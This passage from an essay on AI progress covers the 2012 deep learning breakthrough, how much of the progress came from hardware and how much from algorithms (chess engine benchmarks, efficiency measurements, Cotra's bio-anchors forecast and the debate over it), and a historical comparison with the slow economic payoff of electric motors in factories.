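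Hinton now thinks that "we all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed". He blames labelled datasets that were thousands of times too small, computers that were millions of times too slow, badly set starting weights, and units with the wrong kind of response to their inputs. So Bostrom described the experience of the 1990s accurately, but the method could scale. The network that revived it in 2012 had 500,000 neurons, roughly a hundred times as many as Bostrom thought practical.

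Bostrom gave much less attention to data. He thought cameras, microphones and touch sensors could give a machine a steady flow of experience, and that this was "easily provided even with present technology". He checked that computers would have enough memory for a brain's worth of connections, but said little about how they would learn what to store. Cameras did turn out to be cheap, but a network needs a target to learn from, and raw video doesn't come with one. The obvious target is whatever happens next in the video. More than twenty years after Bostrom's paper, *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, still described representing the many plausible ways a video might continue as "essentially an unsolved problem".

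He expected neuroscience to supply the learning rules. He guessed that the brain uses very few, perhaps two or three, and that researchers were close to identifying them. His leading candidate was Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons it joins are active together, probably combined with some form of learning from reward. A breakthrough came in 2012, the year he had guessed for the neuroscience, but it came from backpropagation, which he had called biologically unrealistic. Of his assumptions, the one about neuroscience failed most completely, but this did not matter much because engineers could use a learning rule that the brain may not use.

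Bostrom's view of architecture held up better. He thought the evidence suggested that the brain does not depend on a huge amount of inborn wiring, though he worried that it might. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, for example, that region learned to respond to visual features. He concluded that a fairly uniform network could learn very different jobs. Engineers have since used one basic network design for translation, finding objects in pictures and solving equations.

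### What came together in 2012

Programs in the ImageNet contest had to name the main object in a photograph, and were marked correct if any of their five best guesses was right. In 2012 a network from the University of Toronto, later named AlexNet, got 16.4% wrong, while the next best team got 26.1% wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.3 million pictures.

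Little in AlexNet's basic design was new. Yann LeCun had been building convolutional networks since the late 1980s, and by the mid-1990s banks were using them to read cheques. A version he described in 1998 had 60,000 parameters, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. AlexNet was a thousand times as large. Researchers had tried applying networks like LeCun's to bigger, more complex images in the 1990s, with poor results.

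The pictures came from ImageNet, a project that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started in the mid-2000s. PASCAL VOC, an earlier contest, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010. The first ImageNet contest, held that year, had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Li's group took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and from search engines. Labelling them was harder. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that selecting and labelling the millions of pictures in the full collection would take more than 18 years, even with dozens of undergraduates helping. Li then heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Using it cut the time to two years, with three people looking at each picture.

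The growth of the web therefore supplied both the pictures and the people to label them, which a faster computer could not have done. But someone also had to think the data was worth collecting. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea too far, and she recalls that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data".

Cheaper computing came from graphics processors, which were developed for video games. They contain many small units that draw different parts of the screen at once, and the work of training a neural network can be divided in a similar way. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, which let programmers use its graphics chips for other work. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had uses like weather simulation and oil exploration in mind. Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two of these chips in his bedroom at his parents' house, hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could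 have. A few AI researchers could now afford the computing they needed without the supercomputer access that Moravec had thought was out of reach.

The web and cheap chips don't explain the changes that made deep networks easier to train. For decades researchers had mostly used units with an S-shaped response, which is nearly flat at both ends. On the flat parts, a small change in the input hardly changes the output, so the error signal tends to fade as it travels back through many layers. A rectified linear unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Bengio and colleagues recall that the ease of training deep networks with these units was "an unexpected and pleasant surprise". AlexNet also used dropout, which switches off half the units at random for each training example to make it harder for the network to memorise the examples.

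A computer from 1986 could have run either trick. The rectified unit takes a single comparison, and neuroscientists had proposed something like it long before. This is the clearest case of a missing idea, though fast chips probably helped people notice that the idea worked. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining his network, and slower hardware would have let him try far fewer versions.

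Several earlier attempts had some of these inputs but not the others:

- LeCun had the network design in the 1990s, but not the data or the chips. His networks read cheques and did badly on larger images.
- Teams in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests had the data but didn't use deep networks. Both winners used an older method called support vector machines, and the 2011 winner barely improved on 2010.
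- A Swiss group had a convolutional network and graphics chips. Its program, DanNet, won four image contests in 2011, but on smaller datasets, and most of the field carried on as before.

*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), an account for the Computer History Museum, concludes that deep networks, big datasets and graphics chips each needed the others. These cases support that conclusion, but they can't show how much the new training tricks added, because no entrant had run an unchanged 1990s network on graphics chips with all of ImageNet.

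Even Hinton, whose team won the 2012 ImageNet competition with AlexNet, had expected something different. In a talk called *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, he had argued that computer vision would probably need about a trillion parameters, as many as the human visual system has synapses, and would therefore have to learn from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet learned from labelled pictures and had about one sixteen-thousandth as many parameters.

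### Text and the transformer

Hinton's point about labels soon became relevant again. Picking one of 1,000 categories conveys at most about 10 bits of information, so the labels on AlexNet's 1.3 million pictures come to less than two megabytes. Moravec had talked about terabytes, far more than people could realistically produce by labeling photographs.

Text solved this problem because researchers can hide a word in a sentence and train a network to predict it, with the hidden word as the correct answer. This method, called self-supervised learning, uses ordinary backpropagation and removes Bostrom's objection that someone has to supply the targets. Hanson's "knowledge-limited" researchers thought people would have to write the knowledge into their programs, as the builders of the Cyc project had been doing by hand for over a decade when Bostrom wrote. They were right that their programs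 knew too little, but by 2020 a program could acquire much of this knowledge from text that people had put online for other reasons.

The web made it possible to collect text on a large scale, perhaps as early as 2005. Search engines had already indexed billions of pages by then, so a determined group could probably have collected a great deal of text. But it would have lacked a good reason to try and the computing power to learn from so much text.

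The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, made that learning much more efficient. Most earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning that they had to finish processing each word before starting the next. A transformer compares each word with the others in the passage, weights those others by relevance, and builds a new representation of the word from the weighted mixture. The comparisons can all happen at once, so thousands of processing units can share the work. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, but on a graphics chip the time saved by working in parallel usually outweighs the extra computation.

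Other networks already used attention, the transformer's central mechanism. Building a whole network out of attention was a new idea, but parallel hardware made it worthwhile. On the kind of machine Moravec had in mind, with one fast processor taking one step at a time, the transformer would have lost much of its advantage.

### Do algorithms follow hardware?

The best reply from defenders of the hardware view is that a method that needs a large machine will look bad on a small one, so researchers may never find it, or may try it and discard it. In that case, the lack of ideas was only a result of the lack of computing power. Someone who worked at Thinking Machines recalls in a Web of Stories interview that people tried neural networks on the company's supercomputers, which were thousands of times too slow to make them work.

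*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides improvements to language models into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly at large scale, and puts the transformer in the second group. It cites earlier work in which LSTMs, the main recurrent networks before 2017, were more efficient at small sizes. In the paper's own experiments on two small models, methods from the large-scale group made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one. A researcher with a 1998 workstation might therefore have built something like a transformer, found that it performed worse than an LSTM, and abandoned it.

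But Sanderson and colleagues also point out that people often identify such methods in small experiments and only later learn how well they scale. The small-scale disadvantage may not be general, either. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that transformers were well ahead of LSTMs even in small training runs, and that the gap grew with computing power.

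For a more direct test, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading open models and estimated how much computing the original researchers used to develop each one. All the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine, whose eight graphics chips together ran at about 85 teraflops. Blue Gene/L could have performed them in about 40 hours at its 2005 speed of 280.6 teraflops, or in about two and a half weeks at a more realistic tenth of that speed.

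The machine that ran the transformer experiments was slower than the fastest machine of 2005, which was at Livermore. Anyone there with the 2017 paper could have repeated its results in 2005. This is about as close as the history comes to showing that an idea was missing.

Barnett counts only published experiments. If researchers had to try a thousand failed designs of the same size for each success, developing the transformer would have taken about 4 × 10²² operations, or four and a half years of Blue Gene/L at full speed. Nobody knows how many designs failed. That number probably matters more than anything else here, because the hardware view depends on discovery taking many attempts that each require a lot of computation.

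The rest of his catalogue supports the missing-idea view less. Barnett gives the hardware speed for 23 of the 36 improvements, and only five of these used hardware no faster than Blue Gene/L in 2005. Many of the others are ways of spreading a large model over thousands of chips, which nobody would have needed without the chips. The number of operations used in these experiments also grew about 2.5-fold a year. Some of that growth may have happened only because people use whatever computing they have, and Barnett expects that researchers with less would find more efficient ways to work.

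### Telling a missing idea from a missing machine

If several groups reach the same result soon after its inputs become available, a lack of those inputs was probably what held it back. DanNet and AlexNet fit this pattern, since they appeared within about a year of each other and a few years after Nvidia released CUDA. By contrast, researchers invented backpropagation several times in the 1970s and 1980s, but its big success came more than two decades later. MIT Technology Review attributes the delay to a lack of computing power, but ImageNet's pictures and labels were also missing for most of that time. If a result arrives long after its inputs become available, the idea itself was missing. The rectified unit is the best example, since nothing about it needed 2012 hardware.

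A better test would be to train a system with today's methods, using only text that was online by 2005 and the 9 × 10²¹ operations that Blue Gene/L could have performed in a year. A modern laboratory could easily afford this, since GPT-3 took more than ten times as many operations. A second experiment would give the best methods of 2005 as much computing as they can use. If the modern system is good and the 2005 methods still do poorly, then better methods were missing. If the modern system is poor and the 2005 methods improve a great deal with more computing, then computing power was missing.

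The modern system would probably write fluent text and answer simple questions. That would have counted as a dramatic breakthrough in general AI, which Bostrom looked for in October 2005 and did not find. The system would still have been far from human-level AI, and the 2005 machine was almost certainly too slow for that as well.

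## How much of AI progress comes from hardware

Researchers have run smaller versions of the 2005 experiment by putting new software on old computers, or old software on new ones, and measuring how much each change helps. Hardware and software both matter a great deal, and their relative contributions depend on how good a result the researchers are trying to reach.

### Old and new chess programs

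Chess is a good place to test how much progress comes from hardware because the old programs still run and ratings put every player on one scale. A new program can beat an old one because it plays better on any computer, or because its programmers wrote it for the faster computers of their time. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Christiano proposed separating these effects by testing old and new programs on both old and new machines. Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ran many of the games.

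Christiano described the results in the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2021 post, comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with Stockfish 8, a program from about twenty years later. Stockfish 8 could have won in 1995 with about one-fiftieth of the computing Fritz used. On newer hardware, the win would have cost far less than a thousandth as much. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings and a factor of 1,000 is about ten, so measured in doublings, hardware contributed at least 60% of the gain.

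Christiano then asked what it would take to match the strength of a 2015 program. Software looks far more important by this measure, because nobody can realistically scale the old programs up that far.

The two answers differ because each doubling of speed adds fewer rating points to a chess program than the one before, and an old program levels off sooner than a new one. To play at Fritz's level, the newer program needs a fiftieth of the computing that the old one does. At higher levels the gap grows, until no machine that could be built would be fast enough for the old program.

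Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, sketched this with a toy formula. Suppose a program's rating is log(log(compute)) + t, where t is time, and computing grows exponentially so that log(compute) = t. Then:

rating = log t + t

yearly gain = 1/t from hardware + 1 from software

Hardware contributes most of the gain when t is small, and software contributes most after t = 1. Steiner estimated the formula by eye from a graph and warned against reading much into it, but it shows how hardware could have driven chess progress early on and software later, without any change in how either one works.

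Hippke's own test covers a shorter period. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), he first ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the size of the gap couldn't be measured. He then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. Over those eight years, a good computer for under $1,000 became about eight times as fast, which is three doublings from hardware. The 2013 version needed 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version, so software added the equivalent of five more.

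Hippke also found that giving the old version eight times as much computing raised its rating by 189 points. This closes half of the 379-point gap on a public rating list, but only 30% of the 631-point gap that the Stockfish team found when its versions played each other. He tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less, and assumed that longer ones would give similar results.

Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 personal computer. Actual PC programs reached that level in about 2006. So for about nine years, ordinary computers were fast enough but nobody had written the program. This is the best available measurement of a delay caused by missing methods, although chess may be unusual. His *Measuring hardware overhang* cautions that many other problems have hard limits on memory or waiting time,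 and that no algorithm would let an Atari drive a car.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

Neural networks allow a similar test. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a network of about 1,000 neurons to read handwritten digits from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, according to Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network 33 years later because he believed it was the first real-world use of a network trained end to end with backpropagation (*Deep Neural Nets*, 2022).

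Karpathy trained the network about 3,000 times faster on a modern computer, in roughly a minute and a half. The faster computer only shortened the training, but he then added modern methods that cut the error rate by 60%, including a better rule for adjusting the weights, slightly altered copies of the training images, and dropout.

A network this small, trained on so few images, has almost no use for 3,000 times more computing, so Karpathy's re-run does not show that better methods alone drove progress. He estimated that datasets and networks had grown about 100-million-fold since 1989. Faster hardware helped mostly by making that growth possible, and the re-run left that growth out.

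### Measuring better algorithms

To compare algorithms with hardware, researchers usually ask how much less computing a new method needs to reach the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They retrained leading models from 2012 to 2019 and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years, as in the usual version of Moore's Law, would have improved only about 11-fold in that time.

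Effective compute is the physical computing used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer's machine becomes ten times as fast and its algorithms need a fifth as much computing, its effective compute grows fifty-fold.

Other estimates of how much algorithms contribute vary. Grace studied six areas in 2013, including chess, Go and factoring large numbers, and found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware. In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that better algorithms double effective compute about every nine months, a finding cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). For language models, three separate estimates imply that the required computing halves every six to eight months, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). That is roughly a threefold to fourfold improvement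 each year.

Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress at a performance level that the field had reached in 2012. The chess results suggest that this kind of measurement underestimates progress, because older methods keep up with newer ones most easily on older targets.

### How Cotra got her date

Cotra's 2020 report was the most careful attempt to use measurements like these to forecast transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then how fast effective compute would grow.

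For the requirement she used six "anchors", which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out:

- The lifetime anchor is the lowest and the evolution anchor the highest. For evolution, Cotra counted only nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that every other animal is a rounding error.
- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- Three neural network anchors assume a network that runs on about as much computing as the brain, and use measured trends to estimate how much training it needs. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse, from seconds of it to years.

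Cotra put 90% of her weight on these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low. *Forecasting transformative AI* explains that the neural network anchors drove most of the result. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it, was then head of Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked. Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*.

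If effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the date follows from a short formula:

years to wait = log(computing needed ÷ computing available now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the computing requirement, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only a few years, but an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait. Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the forecast barely changes if you keep only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network that can plan over hours or days, so the long argument about the nematodes mattered very little.

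### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the amount of computing needed for human-level AI depends on the method, and nobody had the method. He argued that engineers will reach intelligence by a different path from evolution's, so we can learn little about how much computing they will need from how much evolution or a brain used. Alexander compares the change of method Yudkowsky expects to aviation, where nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920. A forecaster in 1900 would have gained little from estimating how much energy a bird uses.

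Kosoy pushed this further in the comments. Cotra's requirement is an amount of computing with 2020 methods, and Kosoy asked what that means if more computing stops improving those methods before they reach human level. No realistic amount of computing would have taken a 1995 chess program to 2015 strength, and the same could be true of 2020 methods and human-level AI. Kokotajlo replied that 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods would probably be enough, and said that Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. This makes the claim definite, though nobody can test it.

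Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly does not make. He also argued, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that people should use the method to set limits on the date. Kosoy described how that could work. If researchers quickly find the best algorithm for whatever hardware they have, they will match the brain by the time they have as much computing power as it uses, and sooner if the brain's own algorithm is a poor one. This assumes that methods catch up with hardware quickly, but in chess they took about nine years.

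Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, people would find something better before then.

Yudkowsky's date now looks better than Cotra's, but his reason for it has held up less well. The nearest thing to the new approach he expected is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. On some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Alexander noticed the jump but doesn't think it was the kind of break that Yudkowsky had in mind.

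### How the forecast turned out

By 2025 there were five years of data to check Cotra's growth rates against. John Crox checked them using Epoch AI's figures, and Alexander reports the results. Davidson's update, which added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, used similar growth rates.

| Yearly growth factor | Assumed | Measured, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | About 2.8 | 3.6 |
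| Better algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude | 22 | 12 |

The assumed figure for physical compute is 3.6 divided by 1.3. The measured growth in physical compute is also 3.6, but this is a coincidence.

The last row is a toy sum that shows how much the growth rate matters. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to Kokotajlo's 10³⁵ means growing by a factor of 10¹²:

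12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years, or about 2042

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) = 12 ÷ 1.029 ≈ 12 years, or about 2032

Cotra's actual model spread probability over many possible computing requirements and let some growth rates change, so the simplified calculation doesn't reproduce her 2052 estimate. But the ten-year difference is about the size of Crox's correction to Davidson's model.

If Cotra had corrected only her estimate of algorithmic progress, she would have forecast that effective compute would grow about 8.3-fold a year and that the wait would be 13 years. She had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was Hernandez and Brown. She also used Christiano's reading of Grace's study of six areas, where the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 36 months. She then assumed slower progress than these sources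 showed, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI.

That adjustment explains only part of the miss. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, which gives a wait of 18 years in the toy sum. The rest of the miss comes from measuring progress on an easy task, matching AlexNet. Alexander says later research found that rates of algorithmic progress differ tenfold depending on the difficulty of the task.

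For the shortest of her neural network anchors, Cotra also assumed that better methods could cut the computing requirement by only about a factor of 100 from its 2020 level. If methods became three times more efficient each year, developers would reach that limit in a little over four years.

Some people saw the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the whole forecast depended on one or two numbers, and briefly mentioned algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities like this instead of ranges. With a range, Cotra would probably have given early dates a higher probability than the roughly 10% she did.

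By a first estimate, physical compute supplied about 54% of the growth in effective compute, counted in doublings, and better algorithms about 46%. Better chips have doubled computing per dollar about every 2.1 years, a 1.4-fold increase each year, which accounts for about a quarter of the growth in physical compute. The rest came from developers spending more money and training for longer.

### Better data

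Researchers estimate "algorithmic progress" by taking the total improvement in AI and subtracting the part that extra computing explains. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of the remainder comes from better training data, so the name is misleading.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effects of data and model design separately. They took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the collections were far larger, and their makers used trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model. Changing only the data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while changing only the model design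 cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Changing both cut the requirement by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so measuring improvements one at a time and multiplying them overstates the total.

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's total, so the result may not hold for big models. A small model can hold little and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Patel and Han also think the main value of better designs was keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't detect.

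### Gains that need a bigger computer

In the chess games, the advantage of a better method grew with the strength of play. If language models work the same way, some of the measured progress in algorithms appeared only because developers kept buying more computing power.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI researchers had estimated in 2024 that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient over that period. Gundlach and colleagues added the published improvements to small models and measured a total gain of less than tenfold. They then measured how fast the gap between transformers and LSTMs grows with computing. At an easy level of performance, the transformer needed about 8 times less computing, and at a harder level 29 times less. Extended to the training runs of 2023, the trend gives:

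352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and text) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The 3.7 comes from a change in how developers divided their computing between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised them to put most of any extra computing into a larger model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the model and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little computing in a small training run but a lot in a large one. These two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in doublings.

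The same work shows that the yearly rate of efficiency improvement depends on the baseline. Its example is a series of modern transformers, each trained with more computing than the last, that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency rises 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything during the series. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are always about twice as efficient, so the rate is 0%.

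Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extended the trend to about 10²², a hundred thousand times further. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calls this extrapolation heroic, but he thinks scale and better data are both important. He doubts that new ideas alone could explain the measured rates. His best guess is that software improves tenfold a year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50 times. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not that different. He also notes that models improved a good deal in the year before he wrote, while training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

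*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes from Gundlach's work yearly algorithmic gains of 1.5-fold for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. If physical compute also grows 3.6-fold a year, effective compute for the largest runs grows ninefold. Counted in doublings, about 58% of that growth comes from physical compute, about 18% from methods that help at any scale, and about 23% from methods that help only with larger amounts of compute. This last share, which Xu and Kosoy were arguing about in 2021, can't be credited to hardware or algorithms alone. The shares are rough, and they leave out reasoning models and most of the gains from better data.

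Cunningham and colleagues use a pair of formulas to show what this means if computing stops growing. Let C be an AI system's capability, A the quality of its algorithms and T its training compute. Most forecasts assume:

C = A × T

An extreme version of scale dependence would be:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. In both formulas, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 raises C to 100,000 in the first formula, but in the second, C stays at 10,000 until someone buys more computing.

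The real relationship is surely less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large machines because they expected larger machines every year. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, and might find some. Academic laboratories, which can't afford the largest runs, already look for such methods to some extent.

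## Why electric motors and computers paid off late

An AI system can become more capable without anyone producing more with it. Economic historians have studied the same gap in older technologies, most often the electric motor. American factories could buy reliable motors from the mid-1880s, but manufacturing output per worker didn't surge until the 1920s.

Electricity is a general-purpose technology, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described in 1995 as one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads its users to further inventions. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, argued to the American Economic Association in 1990 that such a technology brings its full benefits only after people have rebuilt things such as buildings, machines and jobs around it. At the time, economists were wondering why computers had done so little for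 growth. History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* retells his argument. New York and London both had power stations by 1881, but nearly twenty years later there was still little sign that electricity had made firms more efficient.

### From overhead shafts to one motor per machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine drove every machine. Leather belts carried its motion to iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each floor's ceiling, and more belts connected those shafts to the machines below. Devine's 1982 paper *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* traces how factories moved away from this arrangement, based mostly on what engineers wrote in technical journals while the change was happening.

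The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Every shaft turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were running. Estimates of the power needed just to turn the shafts range from a third to three quarters of the engine's output. One textile manufacturer estimated that every 100 feet of shafting took one horsepower, which was a good reason to keep the machines close to the engine. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole factory.

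At first, factory owners switched from steam engines to electric motors but kept everything else the same. The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put electric motors in its basement beside the old steam engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver but did not rearrange its looms.

In the 1890s some factories began to use group drive, in which machines were divided into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. A foreman could stop one group while the others ran, and a breakdown stopped only one department. The Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings that stood at right angles to the main building and would have been very awkward to reach with belts. Within each group, though, the machines still stood along a shaft.

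The last step was unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor and no longer needs a shared shaft. H. C. Spaulding told the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1891 that printers could already equip a printing house without a single shaft or belt. By 1899 the US Government Printing Office ran its presses that way. But in the 1890s and early 1900s most owners used unit drive only for their largest machines.

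With the shafts gone, a machine could stand anywhere a wire could reach. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so material moved from one to the next without doubling back. Cranes could travel overhead where belts used to run. Builders could put in skylights and use lighter walls and roofs, because the building no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. Factories spread out on a single floor, and a firm could add a department without rehanging shafts or stopping production in the others.

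Very little of the gain from electric motors came from saving power. Fuel or purchased electricity for driving machines made up about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so halving it would have saved little. Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric driving often raised a factory's output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the belts.

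These witnesses were enthusiasts, and Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, so their figures are probably somewhat high. But the Government Printing Office, which was a customer, reported 15% more output from its pressroom after the change.

### Why it took forty years

The first American factory motors date from about 1883, but unit drive became the most common kind of electric drive only after the First World War. Spaulding's 1891 lecture shows that the idea already existed by then, but several other things were missing.

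One reason electric motors paid off late was the lack of cheap power. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, and many small firms couldn't afford a power plant. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity from utilities. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, say that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–1917, when utility prices fell substantially and large regional power stations overtook the factories' own generators. This took political change as well as engineering, because the utilities first had to escape regulation by individual towns.

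The machines also had to change. In 1901, toolmakers generally didn't build machines to connect directly to a motor. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

Unit drive also needed more motors, and their total capacity was often five to seven times as large as for group drive. Each motor had to meet its own machine's peak load, whereas a motor serving a group could be sized for the group's average load, because the machines rarely all worked hard at once. Engineers were still recommending group drive for many jobs in 1926.

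The largest obstacle may have been existing factories. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to owners who had no good reason to scrap buildings and equipment that still worked. A firm building a new plant could design it around unit drive, and the investment boom of the 1920s produced many new plants. Other firms needed help to use the motors well. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation without charge.

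### The surge of the 1920s

The table, drawn from Devine's figures, shows how slowly the gains came after factories adopted electric motors. The first three columns give shares of the power capacity that drove factory machines. Steam turbines and internal combustion engines, including petrol engines, supplied the rest.

| Year | Water | Steam engines | Electric motors | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
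|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 21% | 78% | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 13% | 81% | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 7% | 65% | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 3% | 39% | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 1% | 16% | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from supplying 5% of the power driving factory machinery to supplying 53%, but output per hour grew no faster than before. Between 1919 and 1929, factories raised their output by 64% with 5% fewer hours of work and 8% more capital. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital used, had risen by less than 1% a year in manufacturing for about three decades, but rose by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

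The motor shares include every motor, even those that turned old shafts. Nobody collected figures on unit drive itself, so Devine infers its timing from engineers' debates, machine tool design, the growth of utilities and the falling size of the average motor.

The timing alone doesn't show that electricity caused the surge, but David and Wright have better evidence. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a cause that affected nearly all factories at once. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from each unit of capital, reversing a forty-year decline.

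David and Wright don't attribute the gains to electricity alone. Mass immigration from Europe had brought more than a million people a year to the United States before 1914, but the First World War interrupted it, and laws of 1921 and 1924 ended it. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, kept workers longer, and had more reason to use each hour well. Devine also mentions the historian Alfred Chandler's explanation that large companies run by salaried managers coordinated the flow of goods better than markets did. Ford's moving assembly line also spread in the 1920s, partly because Ford was open about how it worked.

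Several of these changes depended on each other. An assembly line works better without shafts in the way, and an expensive electrified plant needs reliable workers because a mistake in one place disrupts the rest. So it may not make sense to ask what share of the surge came from electricity.

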